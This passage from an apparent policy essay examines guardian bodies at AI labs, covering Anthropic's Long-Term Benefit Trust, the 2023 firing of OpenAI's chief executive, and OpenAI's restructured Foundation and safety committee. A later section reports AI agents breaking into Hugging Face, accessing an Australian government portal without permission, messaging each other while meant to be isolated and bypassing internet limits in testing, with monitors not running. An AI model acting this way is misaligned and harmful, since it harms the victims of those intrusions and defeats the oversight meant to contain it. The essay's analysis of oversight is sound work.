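The seven founders may not act as independent checks, though. They left OpenAI together in 2020, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that some of them have known each other for more than a decade. They might share a mistaken belief that a model is safe, in which case each would agree in good faith to overrule the trustees. But they might be reluctant to dissolve the Trust, because outsiders would take it as a sign that Anthropic had abandoned its promises. A dissolution vote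 would be especially embarrassing during a dispute about safety.

Even without a vote, the possibility of dissolution may make the trustees more cautious about using their powers. If they expect the founders to stay united, they may accept one month of tests when they think three are necessary, so that they keep their powers for a more serious disagreement. Outsiders would see a compromise but couldn't tell whether the trustees had accepted it because of the evidence or the threat of dissolution.

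According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions if the Trust lost its special share. They would still be allowed to put safety ahead of profit, but the founders would remain in control of the general vote, and no independent body would protect a director who did so.

### What the Trust is known to have done

The clearest evidence of the Trust's work is its appointments. Its members have chosen their own successors and elected directors. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. In a later discussion of the Trust, the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston quotes the announcement's statement that Trust-appointed directors "now make up a majority of the Board". The Trust reached that majority well before September 2027, the deadline implied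 by the promise of a majority within four years.

KSL reports that Narasimhan also sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A director appointed by the Trust is therefore well placed to learn about problems with a model. It is not public whether he has ever voted to delay a model.

Anthropic's largest known retreat from its commitment to pause came before that appointment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will use as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic can still choose to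 pause, as it did in November 2026 when it postponed training its next model, but it no longer promises to do so in the situation where pausing would hurt the company most.

The trustees' role in this change is unknown. They may have approved it, objected in private, or not been consulted. Trust-appointed directors became a majority seven weeks after the new policy took effect, so they could not have blocked it in February without support from at least one other director. These directors could have pressed to restore the old pledge after April, but there is no public sign that they did.

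Claude Mythos is the model that the Trust is most likely to have helped hold back. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would restrict access to Mythos after tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with extra safeguards against dangerous cyber, biological and chemical uses. The original Mythos has remained available only to selected partners.

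Gadinis, an expert on corporate governance, told NPR that agreement between the Trust and the founders "helped them delay the release of Mythos for several months". He was speaking as an outsider, and neither he nor NPR cites a vote, a recommendation or a removal by the trustees. Anthropic has documented its decision to restrict the model, but not the trustees' role in it. They may have advised the restriction, encouraged managers who were already worried, or only agreed.

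Gadinis adds that Anthropic felt it was ahead of its competitors at the time, so it had less to lose by waiting. If the founders also wanted the delay, the trustees did not have to overrule anyone to get it.

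## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the firing of Sam Altman

A guardian body, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, announced on 17 November 2023 that it had dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. The directors gave way without any court or shareholder reversing their decision, although they had more direct legal power over OpenAI than Anthropic's trustees have ever had over Anthropic.

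### The structure from 2019 to 2023

OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019 because it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) said the nonprofit's board would control the new company. Investors and employees could earn money only up to a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Until they reached the cap, though, investors gained from faster growth as they would in any other company.

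Several rules put the mission ahead of returns. All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to OpenAI's charter came first, even if this cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI states in the charter that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

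The board was therefore a proxy for humanity in a fairly strong sense. Its members had a legal duty to pursue a mission meant to benefit everyone, they could dismiss the chief executive themselves, and investors could not vote them out.

But nobody outside OpenAI had appointed the directors, and a majority of them could add or remove members. State attorneys general could still step in, so *Non-profit motives*, an article written just after the dismissal, slightly overstates the case when it concludes that the board was "answerable only to itself". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which critics of OpenAI's later restructuring addressed to attorneys general, describes the public as the nonprofit's beneficiaries, but the public had no say in who sat on the board.

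Three of the six directors in November 2023 also worked for the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The board therefore included Altman, the person it most needed to supervise. The other three directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

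### How four directors came to agree

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. According to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, an unofficial copy of part of his sworn testimony from October 2025, he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. That happened after several directors left for unrelated reasons. Three of the outside directors from 2019 had left by November 2023, and the board had replaced them with fewer people.

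The board had six members, so the three outside directors needed one insider's vote for a majority. At their request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it only to the outside directors, by disappearing email, because he believed Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

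On 16 November the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal the next day, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no example. It also said that Brockman was being removed as chairman but would stay at the company. He resigned that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relays a report that three more people had left, including the director of research.

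### The five days that followed

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not hear about the firing beforehand. California Insider reports that by Saturday 18 November his lawyers were preparing papers for a new company to employ the people who left OpenAI. Nadella set out to hire Altman and Brockman, and Field reports that he also offered to hire every other OpenAI employee.

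That weekend the board also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday the board said it stood by its decision. It replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming company Twitch. But Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

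By Monday employees were signing a letter to the board in which they threatened to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft. Within days, more than 750 of roughly 770 employees had signed. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had written the case for the dismissal, signed too. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he later explained he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

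Many of the people who signed had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and the shares would have been worth little if all the staff had left.

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Altman accepted an investigation and did not immediately get his board seat back. But Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that jurors in 2026 saw texts in which Altman and Nadella discussed who the new directors should be.

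### What the former directors say

The outside directors mainly complained that they could not supervise OpenAI because Altman did not tell them what it was doing. Toner said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. According to Fortune (2024), she added that Altman could always produce an innocent explanation for each concern, and that this was why the board took so long to act.

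Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI supports much of this. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, a director when ChatGPT came out, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing it without telling them.

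The most serious allegation for absent parties concerns a safety review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts Murati's testimony that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, what a nonprofit's directors should do about such conduct, and he said they could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was a paid witness and had to assume the allegation was true, but his point is sound, because the next model to skip a review might not be safe.

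Sutskever's evidence on this matter was weak. He admitted that his account came from Murati, that he had not asked the company lawyer whose opinion was in question, and that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. His memo suggested several people for the board to interview, but he could not recall discussing those interviews with the directors. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

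### Altman's account and the WilmerHale review

Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. He called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Altman said the directors gave him hardly any reason except that he had not been open with them (Quartz, 2026).

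Sutskever's deposition also describes an earlier dispute over who should sit on the board. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her possible departure with Altman, and at one point supported it. If she had left without being replaced, company insiders would have held three of the five remaining seats. The outside directors therefore had a reason to act soon, whether to protect the board's independence or to protect a colleague.

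The new board's special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the previous board fired Altman because trust had broken down, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the previous board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require it to remove him. It also found that the board had acted quickly and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond.

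These findings are compatible with the former directors' account, since a director can object to being misled about a safety review without believing that the model is dangerous. But only a summary of the investigation is public, and the committee that commissioned it belonged to the board that had replaced the directors under examination. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who led the committee, but that he had been too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

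Few of the witnesses are disinterested either. Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies. Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. But their interests differ, and several of them still say the board knew too little, so that part of the former directors' case seems fairly secure. It is much less clear that Altman's conduct was bad enough to justify dismissing him without an investigation.

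### Why legal control did not hold

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and the dismissal took effect, but they had no way to keep the company running afterwards. An AI developer needs staff, capital and computing power, and the board could not order anyone to continue supplying them.

OpenAI's employees could resign at any time, and Microsoft had offered them similar work under Altman. Signing the letter carried little risk, since nobody had to leave unless the board refused to back down. As more people signed, staying also became riskier, because those who stayed might be left with few colleagues and worthless shares. A board that expected some resignations could have survived them, but not the loss of nearly everyone at once.

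Money was not the only motive for signing the letter. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise go to Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. So someone who fully agreed with the charter could have had a good reason to sign.

Under the 2019 agreements, investors accepted that they might lose their stake for the sake of the mission, but they did not promise to invest again. OpenAI kept needing new money, so it had to stay attractive to investors who were free to refuse. Microsoft, which had put in $13 billion over five years, had influence without a vote on the board. By the end of 2024, OpenAI was arguing that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" to provide money on the scale it wanted.

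Microsoft also supplied much of OpenAI's computing power. It could offer the same kind of computing to a new team of its own, so it did not need to threaten to cut OpenAI off. Nadella testified that Microsoft would still have had a stake in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed.

This undermined a guardian body's strongest threat, which is to let the company fail. When executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied, as Sutskever recalled it, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The remark shocked many people, but it has a basis in the charter. In it, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI also counted its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to succeed.

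A board loyal to humanity could in principle choose to close the company, but closing OpenAI would have protected humanity only if the dangerous work stopped or moved somewhere safer. In November 2023 most of the staff would probably have continued it at Microsoft, whose directors had no primary duty to humanity. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but he said that at that moment it "definitely" would not. The proposed merger with Anthropic might have moved the work somewhere safer, if the staff had been willing to go there.

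### What the board could have done differently

The directors could have checked the memo before acting on it by interviewing the people it named. They would have learned which accusations were true and had firsthand evidence to show others. Sutskever had reason to want secrecy, since Altman might have rallied his supporters as soon as he heard of an inquiry. To address that concern, the board could have put Altman on paid leave while a law firm investigated. Some employees would still have protested, but a mass resignation is harder to organise against an inquiry that might clear their boss.

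The directors should also have established where Murati stood before announcing her as Altman's replacement. She led research, product and safety, and had supplied much of the evidence, so her public support might have reassured the staff. But Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to legitimise the decision before she would serve, and did not tell her team that her own complaints had contributed to it. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." This may or may not be fair to Murati, who says that her complaints were about management and that she wanted Altman to remain.

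A short warning to Microsoft would have been riskier. Nadella believed a director should have called him, but he might have told Altman or used the time to prepare his offer. The board could have limited the risk by calling an hour before the announcement, with a successor in place and a clear explanation ready. Nadella would probably still have worried about losing the staff, but he could have told Microsoft's customers why the board had fired Altman.

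The directors could have published at least one example that outsiders could check. The launch of ChatGPT was an obvious choice because describing it would not have exposed Murati as a source. The directors may have feared a lawsuit, and Altman's texts that weekend suggest that he did too. But careful wording could have reduced that risk, and their silence left employees to guess why they had fired him.

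The measures most likely to work would have taken years. The board could have filled its empty seats with experienced outsiders, required written notice before every release, and negotiated computing contracts with more than one supplier. It could also have spread employees' share sales over regular dates so that no single payout depended on who was chief executive that month. These measures would have made the board less dependent on one company and one executive, but they would not have removed Microsoft's influence.

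### Did investors defeat humanity's proxy?

Some observers concluded that financial interests had prevailed over the public interest, and there is good evidence for part of this. TIME describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable shares. Nadella admitted that a mass departure would have been "obviously bad for Microsoft", according to The American Bazaar. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to make her restore Altman, Fortune (2023) reports. Apart from Sutskever, the directors who lost their seats had no financial stake in OpenAI.

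The board said it dismissed Altman for his lack of candour. It was not trying to stop a release, so the dispute was not a choice between humanity's safety and investors' returns, and nobody knows what the board would have done about a dangerous model. Investors did not create all of Altman's support. Brockman and several researchers left before Microsoft made its offer to the wider staff, and Sutskever, who changed sides, testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity. But the investors won the contest over who would run the company, which also freed them from a board that had been willing to use its power.

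The other common explanation is that the board lost authority because it did not explain itself. Altman, Nadella and Shear all complained that they had not been given proper reasons. Shear's complaint is the most telling, because the board had just chosen him and he had no long loyalty to Altman. The employees' letter also criticised the board's process. Employees who had seen only the board's one vague sentence about Altman's candour had little reason to risk their jobs for the directors.

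Murati's behaviour is the main difficulty for this explanation. She signed the letter even though she had supplied evidence for the memo and had texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. She testified that she had pressed the board for a fuller justification, so perhaps she understood the reasons but found them inadequate. If so, a detailed public statement might not have persuaded hundreds of employees who were closer to Altman than to the board and were about to sell their shares.

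The directors' silence probably did the most damage because employees could leave for Microsoft. If they had faced a months-long job search, many would have complained but stayed, even without an explanation. Since they had Microsoft's offer, the directors needed to convince them that keeping the board in charge was worth a real financial risk. A convincing explanation might have won over enough employees to weaken the threat of a mass departure, and some of those who signed for Campbell's reason would have been the easiest to persuade. The directors had a legal duty to humanity, but they never told the employees who could carry it out how firing Altman served that duty.

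## OpenAI's nonprofit after the 2025 restructuring

After Altman returned in 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the company, at least formally. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder that funded work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the charity, would not accept this. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a different plan after OpenAI offered about 20 commitments in return.

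In the restructuring, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the for-profit company, which is now a public benefit corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The attorney general is therefore also a proxy for absent people.

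### The October 2025 settlement

The Foundation holds the company's Class N shares. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI, these shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors.

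Other shareholders can also remove directors, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of the restructuring's critics. They need a two-thirds vote and cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the deal closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. If votes are proportional to shares and the Foundation opposed a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it, so it would fail without Microsoft's support. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. Shareholders can therefore remove a director they dislike, but they would struggle to take over the board.

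On safety and security issues, the mission-only rule requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. When deciding whether to release a model now or test it for three more months, directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC) have to weigh what the delay would cost investors, but OpenAI's directors have to ignore that cost. The rule doesn't require them to favour delay. They can still consider patients who would wait longer for a treatment, because those patients are part of humanity.

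Directors can still consider money if they think it serves the mission. A director might sincerely believe that humanity is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that staying ahead takes revenue. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also argued that the future will be safer if power is widely distributed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who agreed could cite the mission as a reason to launch.

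The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board. It oversees safety in model development and release, and the settlement gives it a contractual right to approve the company's actions on these matters. It can order the company to stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Anthropic's trustees would need a majority of the directors to do the same. The SSC does not have to replace anyone or win a vote of the company's board, so it is much better placed to stop a launch planned for next week. But OpenAI has not published the contract, the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority, or its own interpretation of "safety and security".

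The attorneys general gained more information than power. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material reduction in its Class N rights. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority. An attorney general who objects must still persuade OpenAI or go to court. Senior managers must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

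### What the nonprofit gave up

The settlement preserved much more of the nonprofit's power than OpenAI's first proposal, but less than the nonprofit had before.

| Matter | 2019 to 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped, at 100 times the investment for the first investors | No cap |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | All profits above the caps | 26% of the shares at closing, and possibly more later |
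| When the mission overrides profit | On every decision | On safety and security issues |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right beyond its other powers |

The caps would have mattered only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. That is also when AI would probably have changed most people's lives, and when a share of the profits would have been worth most to people who own no part of the company.

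Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. It also reports that Microsoft, whose rights previously excluded AGI, will have access to OpenAI's models, including any AGI, until 2032. Under the old terms, the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI if that seemed best for humanity.

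OpenAI defends the exchange by arguing that ordinary shares help it raise capital and attract staff. OpenAI's *Our structure* adds that the Foundation could become the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at closing. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, which pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at closing, so it would have to be worth at least $5 trillion for the warrant to pay out. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant would provide.

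Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed. Its ordinary shares do too, since a delay that reduced the company's value by $10 billion would have cost the Foundation $2.6 billion at its original stake. The mission-only rule forbids directors to consider the financial interests of stockholders, including the Foundation. But a director could reply that the Foundation would have spent the money on medical research, which benefits humanity. The Patagonia example raised the same difficulty.

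### Nearly the same people on both boards

By October 2026 the Foundation's board had eleven members, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. If the company's directors approved a reckless release, those nine would have to decide, as Foundation directors, whether to dismiss themselves. The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board would need the votes of four of the nine to form a majority.

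OpenAI says it wants overlapping boards so that the mission and commercial success advance together, and to avoid "fragmented governance". The old nonprofit board complained that it learned too little, and a director who sits on both boards hears what the company's board hears. But the company can keep the nonprofit informed without having directors in common. The SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, and the settlement entitles him to attend the company's board meetings and receive its papers.

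The nine directors also have two sets of duties. Suppose the company is considering whether to lobby against a costly safety law, and the decision falls outside the mission-only rule. As directors of the PBC, they must balance shareholders' interests against the mission and the people affected, but as directors of the Foundation, they must serve only the mission. The settlement requires the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers to train them on this conflict every year. Training may help conscientious directors recognise the conflict, but it doesn't give them anyone else to report to.

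Some directors also have business ties. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that six of the ten people then on the Foundation's board had commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. A customer may want a careful supplier, so such a tie doesn't always give a director reason to favour haste. The settlement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's own board decide who qualifies.

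The settlement also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met this requirement on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the settlement's first year, accepts this but calls the appointment the bare minimum. OpenAI had earlier said that an existing director would give up a seat on the company's board. It appointed a newcomer instead, so the number of people serving on both boards did not fall.

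Christiano is still a significant choice, because a company looking for an agreeable overseer would probably have chosen someone else. He led OpenAI's research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions until 2021, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, figures he called subjective beliefs. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

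### What the Safety and Security Committee has done

The best evidence of the SSC's work is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee's requests for more information before its final review also delayed releases. Kolter said nobody pushed back when the committee used its authority.

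Kolter, a member of the guardian body, described its interventions under oath, which is stronger evidence than anyone has offered for Anthropic's Trust. He had some reason to present the oversight favourably because OpenAI was a defendant in the case, but other witnesses could have contradicted his specific claim of two delays.

The public doesn't know which models the SSC delayed, for how long, why, or whether the delays came before or after the restructuring. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Managers may respect the committee enough to accept delays that hurt the business, or the committee may have asked only for delays that did the business little harm. Managers who accepted a week's wait for a missing test result might still resist a three-month halt while a rival was launching.

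The committee may also have too little help. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March, mainly for grantmaking, and had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

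The settlement requires the company to supply the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. But employees lent by the company may hesitate to criticise managers they will return to. The Foundation could hire its own experts instead. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year, and the team of ten specialists described earlier would cost 0.5% of that.

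### The Hugging Face incident

About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain's account, based largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, shows that OpenAI's staff had several earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May | One team saw agents exchanging messages when they should have been isolated from each other | Did not understand the significance |
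| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test | Advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 4–7 July | Agents had crashed an internal server | Repaired it and resumed testing |
| Mid-July | They did not know that OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face | Identified the agents about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack |

OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors it uses to check models' reasoning had not run on these tests. It said afterwards that the SSC would oversee its investigation. It is not known whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May, June or early July.

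The answer matters because Kolter's right to information depends partly on what the company's board receives. He is entitled to everything the board sees on safety, but if employees never report a warning to the board, neither he nor the directors will hear of it. This can happen even if nobody conceals anything. The team that noticed the messages in May did not realise what they meant, so it may have seen no reason to tell a board committee.

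OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops models as well as whether it releases them. A veto over releases could not have stopped a model from escaping during testing, but the committee could have required monitors on every test and an immediate report of any escape.

Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. There is strong evidence of poor oversight but weaker evidence of a breach. The rule binds directors, but employees seem to have made the decisions in June and July. Those employees may also have misjudged the danger without thinking about shareholders. If the directors knew of the warnings and let testing continue to protect a launch date, that would be a much clearer breach, but no public evidence shows that they did.

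OpenAI was slow to inform another victim. In June one of its agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. The company identified the breach in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, conceded that the company "should have been a lot faster". Its review of past activity covered an enormous amount of data, which may explain why it did not find the breach until August, but does not explain why it then took weeks to notify the government.

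### The pauses and the models that followed

In August OpenAI paused some training and testing of its next model, Astra, until it could meet stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, *Path to Astra* classified the model as OpenAI's first with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

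OpenAI began to release Astra that week. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, did not yet specify safeguards for models at the Critical level, though OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model got that far. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising safeguards when it needed them. The company did adopt stricter controls, but outsiders had no standard set in advance to judge them by. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, also claims OpenAI failed to publish promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control.

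The SSC has the final say on releases such as Astra's, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site relaying a TechCrunch report. It presumably allowed Astra's release, but its reasons are not public. According to the same report, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for his view of its approach to safety.

A further pause came in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI would stop other training, testing and use of its most capable models whenever they had access to tools. That month the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the model its researchers had worried about.

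There is no clear public record of the SSC's part in any of these decisions. The committee may have demanded the pauses, approved them or heard about them afterwards. If managers acted alone, the pauses are evidence that they can be cautious, but not that anyone can force them to be. The difference would matter when managers wanted to resume, because they could end their own pause at will but should have to satisfy the committee before ending one it had ordered.

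### California's lawsuit and the outside assessors

When the settlement was announced, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said it would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). On 16 November 2026 he sued both the Foundation and the company. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation.

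No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major developer has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Anthropic's and Meta's models have also entered other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's incident was more serious, partly because its agents coordinated on a large scale and its staff noticed the problem early. OpenAI also points out that it published a technical report and commissioned an independent one.

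Bonta sued under California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, not for breach of the 2025 settlement. Those laws also apply to developers that have no nonprofit, so a court could decide the case without ruling on whether the SSC did its job or the directors followed the mission-only rule. Evidence gathered for the case might still show what the SSC knew.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside research groups would examine its models and safeguards. These groups could give the SSC information that depends less on managers, if their findings reach it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from some assessors and choose which employees they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions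 the article describes come largely from the announcements. Some are reasonable, since an assessor doesn't need every trade secret, but the SSC would be a better judge of what to withhold than the managers under examination.

The settlement's annual report is an obvious place to explain the committee's role. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not yet published one, although it was not yet due. The first report should have appeared by about the end of October, but it is unclear whether it has. The coalition asked OpenAI to include the dates of the delays Kolter mentioned, the resources available to the SSC and what the committee heard before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could probably provide all of this without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

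### What a stock-market listing could change

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be publicly traded in 2027 or sooner. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* argues that a listing would increase the pressure to make money for shareholders. A halt could lower the share price within hours, and many employees would see the effect on their own savings. The mission-only rule would still forbid directors to consider these financial effects, but directors would find them harder to ignore.

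A stock market listing would not automatically end the Foundation's control, since its power to appoint directors comes from its Class N shares and does not depend on how much of the company it owns. But if the company sold new shares, the Foundation's percentage of the ordinary shares would fall. Not For Private Gain estimates that fundraising in March 2026 may already have reduced it from 26% to about 22%. If it fell to 15%, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take the votes of about 78% of the other shares, instead of the 90% needed when it held 26%. Microsoft might also sell some of its stake and lose the ability to block such a vote alone.

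The greater risk is that OpenAI changes the Class N rights or the SSC's contract to make its shares easier to sell in a listing. The company would need the Foundation's approval to weaken the Class N rights, and California would get 21 days' notice before the Foundation approved the change. But nine of the eleven people voting for the Foundation would also be directors of the company. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both sets of powers will remain in place.

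A listing could also help the public understand how OpenAI is governed. Anthropic disclosed much more about its Trust's powers when it had to file a prospectus, and OpenAI would have to explain to investors who controls its board. Prospective shareholders may also want to know exactly when a committee of a charity can stop the company from releasing its main product.

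## How guardian bodies are captured or worn down

A guardian body can fail even when its founding documents are sound. Its members may come to see every question as the managers do, or it may lose the powers it started with. Either can happen so slowly that no single step looks alarming.

### Capture, erosion and honest agreement

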